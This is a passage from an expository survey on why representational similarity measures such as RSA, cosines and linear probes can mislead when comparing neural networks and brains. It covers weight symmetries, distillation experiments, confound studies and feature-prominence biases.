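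Braun and colleagues described every pair of matrices that achieves the lowest possible training error. With no further requirement, the hidden activations can have almost any geometry. For a task in which the network had to learn where items belonged in a hierarchy, they found an optimal solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix was highly structured, but the structure had nothing to do with the hierarchy. Requiring W₂W₁ to be as small as possible makes no difference, because Q cancels in the product.

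The geometry becomes unique, up to rotation, if we require the two layers to be small individually. Minimising the total squared size of the hidden activations and of W₂ gives a similarity matrix that reflects the hierarchy. Minimising the size of W₁ and W₂ instead gives a matrix that reflects a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. The data fully determine the geometry in each case, but the two geometries differ, so RSA would show an imperfect match between two networks that compute the same function on the training data.

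### Why noise in the weights matters and noise in the input does not

Trained networks and brains often do have a geometry that reflects their tasks, and Braun and colleagues looked for a reason. They found that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise requires such a geometry. Input noise passes through the whole network, so the error it adds depends only on the size of the product W₂W₁, which stays the same whichever Q we insert.

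Noise in the weights is different because it enters between the layers. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to multiply its input by 4. It could use weights of 2 and 2, or of 0.5 and 8. A small error in the first weight reaches the output multiplied by the second weight, and a small error in the second reaches it multiplied by the hidden activation. For an input of 1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the output is about 0.01 × (2² + 2²) = 0.08 for the balanced network and 0.01 × (0.5² + 8²) = 0.64 for the unbalanced one.

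In a larger network, the same trade-off applies to every direction that the task uses and fixes how far the hidden activations spread along each one. Noise in W₂ multiplies all hidden activity, so activity that the task doesn't need only adds error to the output. The best solution has none, which leaves only the task-specific geometry. (The exact theorem assumes a certain ratio between the noise in the two layers.) This suggests why separately trained networks might come to resemble one another, but Braun and colleagues call it an inductive bias and warn against assuming that it holds in any particular case.

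### How far the freedom extends in nonlinear networks

Nobody has an equally complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, but Braun and colleagues showed that their activations can also vary a lot without changing the network's behaviour. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned the same class to every training image. This adjustment allowed the output probabilities to change, but other transformations that preserved the outputs exactly also produced a similarity matrix unrelated to the task.

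In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes can alter the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. For example, we can add a unit that has no effect on the output. We can also replace a unit with ten copies and give each copy a tenth of the original's influence on the output.

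The output stays the same in both cases, but the similarity matrix changes because it is a sum with one term for each unit. Having ten copies of a unit makes its term ten times as large, and a unit whose output is never used contributes as much as any other. Theiss and colleagues found nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices in small networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated matrices in networks that computed different functions. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can make the geometry unique again under certain conditions.

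Adding and duplicating units would work just as well in the MLP layers of a transformer. In the residual stream, though, there is less scope for inserting Q than the linear result suggests, because a transformer normally divides the stream by something close to its length before each layer reads it. Stretching the stream changes that length, so later weights can't simply undo a stretch. Rotating it leaves the length unchanged, but rotations preserve all cosines. The theorem therefore doesn't show that cosines in a real residual stream could take any value while the model behaved identically. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) treats hidden activations in general as defined only up to an invertible linear map, which would make every cosine depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the residual stream doesn't allow that much freedom. The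 theorem does apply inside an attention head, where two matrices process the information being copied with nothing nonlinear between them.

Identical activations do not imply identical function either, because different weights can be applied to them. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, kept the prompt the same across tasks and changed only which word counted as the correct answer, so the activations were identical. A method that used only activations to predict which training data would help with a new task was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the model's errors was right 67 per cent of the time.

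### What identical behaviour does determine

Identical behaviour still determines much about the last activation. Suppose two language models have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions, m, and give the same probabilities for every input. Let h and h′ be their last activations on a given input. The ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is the same in both models, so the dot product of h with the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings equals the corresponding dot product for h′.

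If we choose m differences that together span the space and make them the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the other model, this becomes Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′. We can solve it for h:

h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′

The matrix in front of h′ is the same for every input, so the last activations of one model are a fixed linear transformation of the other's. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021. The result requires the vocabulary to be larger than the number of dimensions, as it is in most modern language models, and both the activations and the differences between unembeddings to span the whole space (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*). The models don't need the same architecture or number of layers, but the result doesn't extend to their earlier layers.

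An invertible linear map preserves straight lines, parallel directions and anything a linear probe can read. If a probe detects lies from the last activation of one model, a probe with suitably transformed weights will give exactly the same scores on the other. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under specific conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. But an invertible linear map need not preserve angles or relative distances, so identical behaviour can guarantee that two models agree on decodability without guaranteeing that they have the same geometry.

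So it matters which version of the linear representation hypothesis a paper relies on. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of these hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If any invertible map counts as a change of coordinates, the claim that truthfulness is linearly decodable is still true or false of a model, but the claim that the truthfulness direction is perpendicular to the sentiment direction is neither unless we also specify how to measure angles.

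### Nearly identical behaviour

Two separately trained models never behave identically, so the theorem is useful in practice only if similar behaviour implies similar activations. Whether it does depends on how one measures similarity of behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log-probability over tokens, weighting each token by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map brings their activations close together. The differences can be concentrated in tokens so improbable that they barely affect the average.

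The logit distance, which Nielsen and colleagues propose instead, is the root mean square difference between the two models' centred lists of logits, and it gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. They prove that if d is this distance, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

The mean canonical correlation is 1 when two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other. The number μ measures how much one model's logits vary along the least variable of the m dimensions they occupy. The guarantee weakens if some dimension barely affects the logits, because the activations could then differ along it without changing behaviour much.

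A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if every token's probability stays at or above some minimum τ. In that case, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/100,000, so this multiplier is at least 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 53,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

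Nielsen and colleagues tested what this means for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and its ten-dimensional last activation also encoded 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The researchers trained the students only on the teacher's class predictions.

| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
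|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | n/a |
| Student minimising KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student minimising absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student minimising squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at naming birds, but a probe could recover almost nothing about the attributes from it (guessing would give an accuracy of 0.03). An auditor who had found a concept in the teacher would have been wrong to assume that the student had it too, even though the two behaved almost identically. The experiments used image models, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also note that other researchers have found strong linear similarity between models trained with the ordinary loss, which is closely related to KL divergence. Something else about training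 may therefore produce the similarity that the loss doesn't guarantee.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that behaviour may constrain some relations more than others. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point and had two-dimensional last activations. Some classes were neighbours in all ten networks, but others had different neighbours in different runs. The paper tentatively suggests that separating very similar images would hurt performance, while other classes can be placed in several positions equally well.

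### Hard tasks and minimal networks

None of these results guarantees anything about the middle of a network. In *Contravariance Theory*, however, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions two networks that solve the same hard task must be alike throughout. They start from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to do it.

They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a shift turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match up to scale. They prove that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the units that the task uses. The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each unit in use puts a kink in the next layer's function at the point where the unit switches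 on. A linear map can't remove or move a kink, so if the two networks are weakly aligned before and after the units, their kinks must coincide.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units a layer needs to solve it. If a layer has 1,000 units and no network of that design can do the task with fewer than 600, at least 60 per cent of the units must match. A further theorem shows that agreement at the last layer implies agreement at each earlier layer, so two networks that agree on their outputs also agree inside.

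This theorem requires the networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant. It also allows exceptions for certain combinations of weights. Weights picked at random have zero probability of being exceptions, but training doesn't pick weights at random, and whether it tends towards the exceptions is an open question. Versions for approximate agreement contain constants that nobody has yet worked out for standard networks. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use much of their width, since making models larger keeps improving their predictions. That is a reasonable guess, but they agree that it needs to be tested, for instance by removing units and measuring how much performance drops.

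They also suggest that the search for the right way to compare models and brains is "a bit moot". That seems too strong for anyone who uses RSA, since their own analysis shows that two networks can have perfectly matched units but very different similarity matrices when one has more copies of some units. Centred kernel alignment has the same problem. They propose removing the redundant part before comparing the rest.

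In transformers, the theorems establish a match between two models' MLP units and between their attention heads, but only weak alignment between their residual streams. Weak alignment is enough for a probe to carry over from one model to the other after a suitable transformation. However, it doesn't preserve the angles between directions in the residual stream, which is where concept directions usually lie.

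### Choosing a better way to measure angles

If the ordinary dot product depends on arbitrary coordinates, one could replace it with a measure that doesn't. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose one, the causal inner product, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It is meant to make two concept directions perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. In practice, they calculate it for two directions v and w as vᵀC⁻¹w, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. This gives less weight to directions in which the unembeddings vary a lot.

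This product survives all the changes to the last step described above. Adding a vector to every unembedding affects neither C nor a direction computed from differences between unembeddings. If we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix B, then v becomes Bv, w becomes Bw and C becomes BCBᵀ, and the matrices cancel:

(Bv)ᵀ(BCBᵀ)⁻¹(Bw) = vᵀC⁻¹w

So two models with identical probabilities would agree on these angles even if they disagreed on every ordinary cosine. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same adjustment can also bring the last activations and the unembeddings into the same space without changing any prediction.

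Well-defined angles don't necessarily reveal how concepts are related. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, including places where they shouldn't. One likely reason is that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically within about 0.016 of zero. We would therefore expect a value near zero for gender and language even if the method had found nothing. Clearly larger values for related concepts under the same procedure would be better evidence. The construction also relies on the unembeddings, so its results don't directly apply to directions in the middle layers, where the model may encode a concept differently.

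### Which of these networks training finds

One objection is that most of these alternative networks will never exist. Braun and colleagues had to use a special optimisation procedure to arrange a model's activations in the shape of an elephant. Ordinary training from small starting weights had first given the digit network a geometry that reflected its task. Many training methods also include weight decay, which penalises large weights in each matrix separately and so resembles the penalty under which Steck and colleagues found a unique answer.

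Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to reach solutions in which the representations of independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, even though the objective of predicting the next token doesn't single out that dot product.

The GloVe word vectors also support the objection. Their training objective depends on dot products between two sets of vectors, so we could multiply one set by any invertible matrix and compensate in the other without changing the objective. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine the cosines between words. Yet those cosines worked well for solving analogies, which would be very unlikely if training had left the vectors in arbitrary coordinates.

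Ordinary cosines can thus reflect meaning even though the loss function doesn't guarantee it. But the information they carry depends on the starting weights, the penalties and perhaps the optimiser used in training. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in deep models, because different layers may have different penalties and so different implicit scales. A cosine of 0.6 at layer 10 may not mean the same as a cosine of 0.6 at layer 30, or at layer 10 of a different model.

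## Experiments on networks whose features are known

The theorems are about networks that could exist, but researchers mostly compare networks that ordinary training has produced. Nobody knows which properties of the input such a network relies on, so it is hard to show that a similarity score is misleading. Some researchers have therefore built networks after deciding what each one would have to learn, checked that it had learned it, and compared the activations in the usual way. Some networks scored as almost identical even though they relied on entirely different properties, and others scored as very different even though they had learned the same task perfectly.

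### Birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes

The simplest example needs no training. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) represents each object as a point on a plane, with invented coordinates. One dataset has 50 birds scattered around (1,8) and 50 bicycles around (8,1). The other has 50 dogs around (1,1) and 50 aeroplanes scattered more widely around (8,8).

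Two systems turn these points into activations. In the first, the dot product of two activations is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the points on the plane and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The dot product is 1 when the points coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. In the second system, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two points, measured at the origin. The first system needs infinitely many dimensions, while the second places every point on a circle of radius 1, keeping its direction but discarding its distance from the origin.

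| Centres of the two groups | Distance between them | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (1,8) and bicycles (8,1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Dogs (1,1) and aeroplanes (8,8) | 9.9 | 1 |

Two birds are close together and lie in nearly the same direction from zero, while a bird and a bicycle are far apart and lie in different directions. The first system, which compares distances, and the second, which compares directions, therefore both give high similarities within each group and low ones between the groups, and their similarity matrices correlate strongly. The first system also separates dogs from aeroplanes, because the centres of these groups are just as far apart. The second system doesn't separate a typical dog from a typical aeroplane, because both lie in the same direction. It can even give two dogs a lower similarity than a dog and an aeroplane. For example, dogs at (2, 0.5) and (0.5,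 2) are only 2.1 apart, but their cosine is 0.47. The two matrices therefore correlate weakly on this dataset.

Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect, in which two systems have similar geometries even though they process their inputs in very different ways. The change in score between datasets is a modulation effect, in which the score depends on the inputs used to compare the systems, even though the systems themselves stay the same.

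The high score for birds and bicycles correctly reflects that both systems separate the two groups, but it would be a mistake to infer that they do so in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues chose the functions and the points to produce this result, so it shows only that such a case is possible.

### A network that looks at one pixel

Their next experiment used trained networks and real photographs. They further trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories such as ships, dogs and cats. They then recorded its activations at the last convolutional layer and calculated the median distance between each pair of categories.

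The researchers then added one pixel to every picture, at a position that depended only on the picture's category. For one version of the dataset, they used a computer search to find ten positions whose distances from one another correlated above 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. If that network placed dogs near cats, the dog pixel would tend to be near the cat pixel. In a second version the correlation was close to 0, and in a third it was negative. They used ten sets of positions for each version and trained new networks on the altered pictures.

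An ordinary confound is a feature that indicates the category. Dujmović and colleagues call the pixel in the first version a second-order confound because the distances between its values also match the distances between the categories. They suggest that this can happen with natural properties too. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and have similar shapes, while dogs differ from them in both. A system that represented only shininess could therefore have much the same geometry as one that represented only shape.

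The accuracy tests show what each network relied on. The network trained on ordinary pictures did equally well with and without the pixel. The networks trained on altered pictures had perfect accuracy when the pixel was there and were close to chance when it wasn't. The researchers then used RSA to compare each of these networks with the ordinary one.

| How pixel positions related to the ordinary network's geometry | RSA score without the pixel | RSA score with the pixel |
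|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | low | close to the score between two ordinary networks |
| Uncorrelated | low | much lower |
| Negatively correlated | low | lowest |

All three groups differed from one another when the pixel was present (p < 0.001), but not detectably when it was absent (every p above 0.954). The effect of adding the pixel therefore depended heavily on where the pixels were, and the supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports a large interaction (F(2, 297) = 289.27, partial η² = 0.66).

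All these networks had learned the same ten categories, and shared labels can raise a similarity score by themselves. They can't explain much here, though. The researchers compared 50 pictures, five from each category, which gives 1,225 pairs, and only 100 of those pairs share a category. The score mostly depends on how the ten categories are arranged. (The five pictures were the ones whose activations best matched the average for their category, so the comparison was also tidier than one with randomly chosen pictures.)

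The networks do not seem to have differed only in the final classifier. If their activations had been similar, the scores should have been high wherever the pixels were, and also when there were no pixels, but they were not. Similar activations were plausible because the pixel networks and the ordinary network had all begun with the same training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

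A follower of Churchland might accept the result and say that the two networks do represent the ten categories alike, because their geometries match. On that view, removing a single pixel from each picture would eliminate the content the networks share. The view also leaves out whether both networks recognise a ship by how it looks, which is what most researchers want to learn from the comparison.

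### The same trick with brains

Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the ordinary network's geometry with that of the macaque inferior temporal cortex, using recordings from two monkeys that viewed 3,200 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. This time the clue was a white patch of five by five pixels, because a single pixel was too hard to learn from so few images. They trained the patch networks from scratch, so earlier training on photographs could not explain a match.

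When the patch positions correlated positively with the monkeys' geometry, the patch networks' RSA scores with the monkeys did not differ significantly from those of networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.384). This doesn't establish that the scores were equal, but when the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually instead of averaging by category, the patch networks scored higher than the networks trained on unaltered images. Scores were significantly lower for the other two arrangements of patches.

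The result is striking, but two features of the design made it easier to get. Eight categories have only 28 distances between them, and the researchers could choose 16 coordinates, two for each patch, to fit those distances. More importantly, the monkeys never saw the patches. The study compared a monkey's response to a picture of a chair with a network's response to the same picture with a white square on it. In an ordinary study both systems see the same picture, so a confound would have to be part of that picture.

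A fair objection is that real photographs don't contain dots placed to match a monkey's brain, so the last study placed the dots without using brain data. Its 910 images, which neuroscientists had already used to compare people with monkeys, came from six categories (human and animal bodies, human and animal faces, and natural and artificial objects). These categories form a hierarchy, so Dujmović and colleagues put the dots for animate things closer to one another than to the dots for inanimate things, and the dots for faces closer to one another than to the dots for bodies. They made five such arrangements by hand. For comparison, they trained other networks with the dots at random positions.

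The networks trained on the hierarchical dots matched the human inferior temporal cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.647). The networks trained on random dots scored significantly lower. The interaction between the dots' arrangement and their presence was smaller than in the macaque study (partial η² of 0.23 versus 0.85), but the researchers hadn't tuned anything to the brain.

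The hierarchical dots are a better model of what might go wrong in practice. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour, texture and probably many other ways. A system that relied on any one of these properties could have roughly the right geometry. The ordinary networks may well recognise objects more as humans do, but their RSA score is no evidence of this if a network that only looks for dots can equal it.

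Dujmović and colleagues go further and call the error of inferring a shared mechanism from a high score "not just possible but also probable". That seems too strong. The hierarchical study makes the error plausible but, as they say, can't show whether such confounds produced the similarities in published studies. To find out, someone would have to identify the confounds, and natural images have a vast number of properties to search.

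### Designing inputs that separate the confounds

The usual statistical precautions don't help much with an unknown confound. Cross-validation tests a result on held-out images, but if glossiness correlates with shape throughout the collection, it also does in those images. A researcher can subtract a confound's influence or balance it across conditions only if they already know what the confound is.

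A better remedy is to design the inputs, as with the green but ripe apples. If one system might represent shininess and the other shape, the researcher can add matt light bulbs and glossy dogs, which the two systems should group differently. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that researchers will have to manipulate images in this way to compare networks with people using RSA. It also suggests that the issue matters so much in vision science because networks with high RSA scores have a reputation as good models of human vision, although they fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision.

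Researchers can also choose inputs on which two candidate models disagree, as Golan and colleagues did with their "controversial stimuli". Or they can write down the dissimilarity matrix that a hypothesis predicts, such as one based only on image brightness, and check how well it explains the data. RSA then compares stated hypotheses, and Dujmović and colleagues consider this a sound use of it. They object to using a complex system as the standard when nobody knows which properties produced its geometry.

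The problem extends beyond RSA. Brain-Score, a benchmark for models of vision, ranks networks partly by how well their activations predict the activity of neurons. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on the same macaque recordings to find which visual features were responsible for good predictions. They concluded that predictive accuracy is not a good measure of alignment.

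The same approach works for text. Suppose two language models seem to arrange requests by how harmful they are. Requests for similar kinds of harm tend to use similar words, so one of the models may be arranging them by vocabulary. To tell the difference, a researcher could include harmless requests with violent words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests in polite medical language. These inputs rule out only the confounds that someone has thought of, but they are still much better than a collection in which harm and vocabulary always go together.

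### An easy feature and a hard one

The experiments so far found high similarity scores between networks that rely on different features. Low scores can be just as misleading. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small multi-layer perceptrons on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to report the value of one entry, and a second had to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining 27 entries were irrelevant.

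The first task is easy because the network only has to copy a number. The second is harder because changing any one of the four entries always reverses the answer, and no weighted sum of the entries does that. The networks learned both tasks and were perfectly accurate on new lists. They computed each answer by applying a set of weights to the last hidden layer. If activations reflected only what a network computes, one might expect the two features to be about equally prominent in that layer.

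Lampinen and colleagues measured prominence by the share of the variance in the activations that a feature explains:

R² = 1 − (variance left over after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variance)

In *Representation biases*, which discusses these experiments and what they mean for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. If each feature has its own direction and is present half the time, this tenfold difference means that switching the easy feature moves the activation about 3.2 times as far as switching the hard one. The difference doesn't make the output less accurate, because the last set of weights can amplify the smaller signal.

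A researcher who didn't know about the hard feature could easily miss it. Researchers often inspect activations by plotting them along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. On the first two components, the activations form two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature makes no visible difference. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to recover its accuracy on the hard ones.

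They also confirmed that the weak signal was the one the network used. They computed a concept direction for the hard feature and added it to or subtracted it from individual activations. This reversed the network's hard answer for every list without changing any easy answer, and it took a smaller push than reversing the easy answers. So a feature can explain 5 per cent of the variance and still completely control one of a network's two outputs.

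### Why the easy feature is more prominent

This is partly because the network learns the easy feature first. In these networks, the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard task first and added the easy task later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance.

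The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several dissimilar ways. The simplest such feature is whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. One network might have units for "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", and subtract the second from the first. Another might have units for "only X is 1" and "only Y is 1", and add them.

| X and Y | Activation in the first network | Activation in the second network | Answer in both |
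|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) | no |
| 0 and 1 | (1,0) | (0,1) | yes |
| 1 and 0 | (1,0) | (1,0) | yes |
| 1 and 1 | (1,1) | (0,0) | no |

Both networks are always right. But the first gives the same activation to the two "yes" cases and different activations to the two "no" cases, while the second does the opposite. Of the six distances between inputs, four are 1 in both networks. The other two are 0 and 1.41 in the first network, and 1.41 and 0 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.79, so RSA would indicate that two networks computing an identical function have nearly opposite geometries. No transformation could turn either set of activations into the other, because each network discards a distinction that the other one keeps. (The theorem that makes the last activations of identical language models linearly equivalent doesn't apply here, because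 it needs more outputs than dimensions.)

To test this explanation, Lampinen and colleagues gave every possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. This measure captures any way of computing the feature from those inputs. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both tasks at once, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard task first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions together seem to account for most of the effect.

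Other details of training mattered. A feature present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In small transformers, features generally explained more variance if the model had to report them earlier in its output or if they had more possible answers. Near the output, for instance, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

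Networks sometimes represent a hard feature more strongly than an easy one. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave hard features a slight advantage when the researchers combined it with certain optimisers and trained for long enough. Predicting which features are prominent would therefore be hard in a network whose training was more complicated, and correcting for their prominence would be harder still.

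### How RSA then ranks the wrong networks as similar

A small calculation shows how much this can distort RSA. Suppose one network computes both features, a second computes only the easy one, and a third computes only the hard one, so the first network shares exactly one feature with each of the others. In the first network, the easy feature contributes ten times as much as the hard one to the squared distances between activations. If the two features are independent and nothing else affects the activations, the first network's squared distances have a correlation of 10/√101, or about 0.995, with the second network's and 1/√101, or about 0.1, with the third's.

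In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature had geometries very similar to those of networks that used only the easy one. They also found that networks that had learned the hard feature resembled one another much less than those that had learned the easy feature.

Their experiments with images show how much the scores can vary even when both networks learn the same task. They generated pictures of objects with independently chosen shapes, textures and colours, and trained each network to report one of these properties. Pairs that had both learned shape had an average RSA score of 0.624, while pairs that had both learned texture, which was harder, averaged 0.408. Pairs of untrained networks with random weights scored 0.619, so two networks that had learned the same property could be less similar by this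 score than two untrained ones.

In later experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on many pairs of features. Two networks that had both learned the same pair of hard features could be less similar to each other than each was to a network that had learned only easy features. Measuring distances by cosine gave much the same result. This also undermines a standard safeguard in neuroscience, where researchers often treat the similarity between two people's brains as a ceiling on how closely a model can be expected to match a brain, on the assumption that any remaining difference is noise. If two brains compute the same hard feature in different ways, that difference may include the most interesting part of the computation, and a model could reach the ceiling without being able to do the hard task.

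Two networks can even represent the same single feature in the same style and still have different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode an angle. Each responds most to one preferred angle, and its response falls to zero 90 degrees away. The preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, but the first can be anywhere. Suppose they are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in one network, and 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees in another. Both networks encode every angle perfectly, and they work equally well for any task that treats all angles alike.

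Suppose we test both networks with inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In the first network, each input activates a single neuron, so the activations for different inputs always have a dot product of 0. In the second, each input activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one of them, so their activations have a dot product of 0.5. If we move all the inputs by 45 degrees, the two networks swap their matrices of dot products. If we move them by 22.5 degrees instead, the matrices are identical, with dot products of 0.35 between neighbours. The choice of inputs can therefore exaggerate a difference that doesn't matter for the task, or hide it completely.

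Calling this a bias is open to objection, because the easy feature really is more prominent in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations to predict a label strongly and equally related to both features, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. RSA measures this difference in prominence correctly. The mistake is to treat prominence as a measure of which features a network computes or how much its behaviour depends on them.

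There is also no obvious way to adjust the score. Scaling up every weak signal to match the strong ones would also scale up noise and dimensions that don't affect behaviour. In the small network with two outputs, that includes all but two dimensions of the last layer. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system can do and then looking for the activity responsible for each ability. This is straightforward with two outputs, because researchers would soon find that the prominent feature controls only one of them, but it is much more work for a system that can hold a conversation.

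### Computing with encrypted numbers

All the networks above represent their features in a form that a simple probe can read, but computation doesn't require this. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version for addition encrypts a number by multiplying it by 37 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. This turns 3 into 10 and 5 into 84, and adding the encrypted numbers gives 94. Multiplying 94 by 71 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 101 decrypts it to 8, the correct sum. But the distances between encrypted numbers have little to do with the distances between the originals. The encrypted forms of 3, 4 and 6 are 10, 47 and 20, so 3 now seems closer to 6 than to 4.

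This toy encryption scheme is easy to crack and can only add. Full homomorphic encryption can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications, and secure versions use randomness, so the same number can have many encrypted forms. An observer without the key could record every intermediate step of a perfectly systematic computation and find no useful pattern in the distances between encrypted values. If two machines ran the same program with different keys, representational similarity analysis (RSA) would show no similarity between them.

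We shouldn't expect a trained network to work like this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may be part of what pushes brains and networks towards simpler formats. The example refutes only the strongest claim for similarity, which is that a system must have an orderly geometry if it computes something in an orderly way. Braun and colleagues had already used their elephants to make a similar point about networks that perform a task perfectly.

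### How often this happens in large language models

These experiments show that both kinds of error occur in trained networks and are sometimes dramatic, but they don't show how often the errors occur. The networks in the mimic experiments were image classifiers that the researchers had deliberately given a shortcut. The transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained were tiny by current standards and classified short artificial sequences rather than continuing ordinary text. A language model's representation of a word can change a great deal with context, which these tasks barely tested. There is some evidence from larger networks, though these weren't language models either. Fel and colleagues found in 2024 that image networks trained on ImageNet also learned simpler features earlier and relied on them more.

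A measurement from a language model weakly supports the same conclusion. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a model that completes sentences with the right name. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into many separate features, and identifies fifteen of these features as carrying information about names. Together they explain 30.7 per cent of the variance in the activation at the end of the sentence, while the full set of features explains 99.7 per cent. So most of what determines the distances between these activations lies outside the features that the researchers had connected with the task. But the rest may include other parts of the same computation, and the study doesn't show that comparing two models by these distances would give a wrong answer.

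Simulations can give an error rate for a particular set of candidate models. The researcher generates data from one candidate and tests whether the method identifies it. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the correct model ranked first less than 80 per cent of the time, even with data on millions of item triplets. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), RSA became markedly less accurate when the irrelevant features were more strongly correlated with one another. This fits the earlier results, since ordinary RSA counts every feature that affects the distances, relevant or not. These error rates don't apply directly to a comparison of two language models, because nobody has a list of candidates that is sure to include the correct one.

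Some complications in brain research don't arise with language models. *Challenges for using Representational Similarity Analysis to Infer Cognitive Processes* simulates three models of how people read words. In the first, each stage finishes before the next begins. In the second, the stages overlap, and in the third they also influence one another in both directions. Brain scans are too slow to separate the stages, and at that speed only the first model gives a straightforward link between similarity and level of processing. Researchers can record a language model's activations at every layer and token, so they can avoid this blurring unless they average across layers or tokens.

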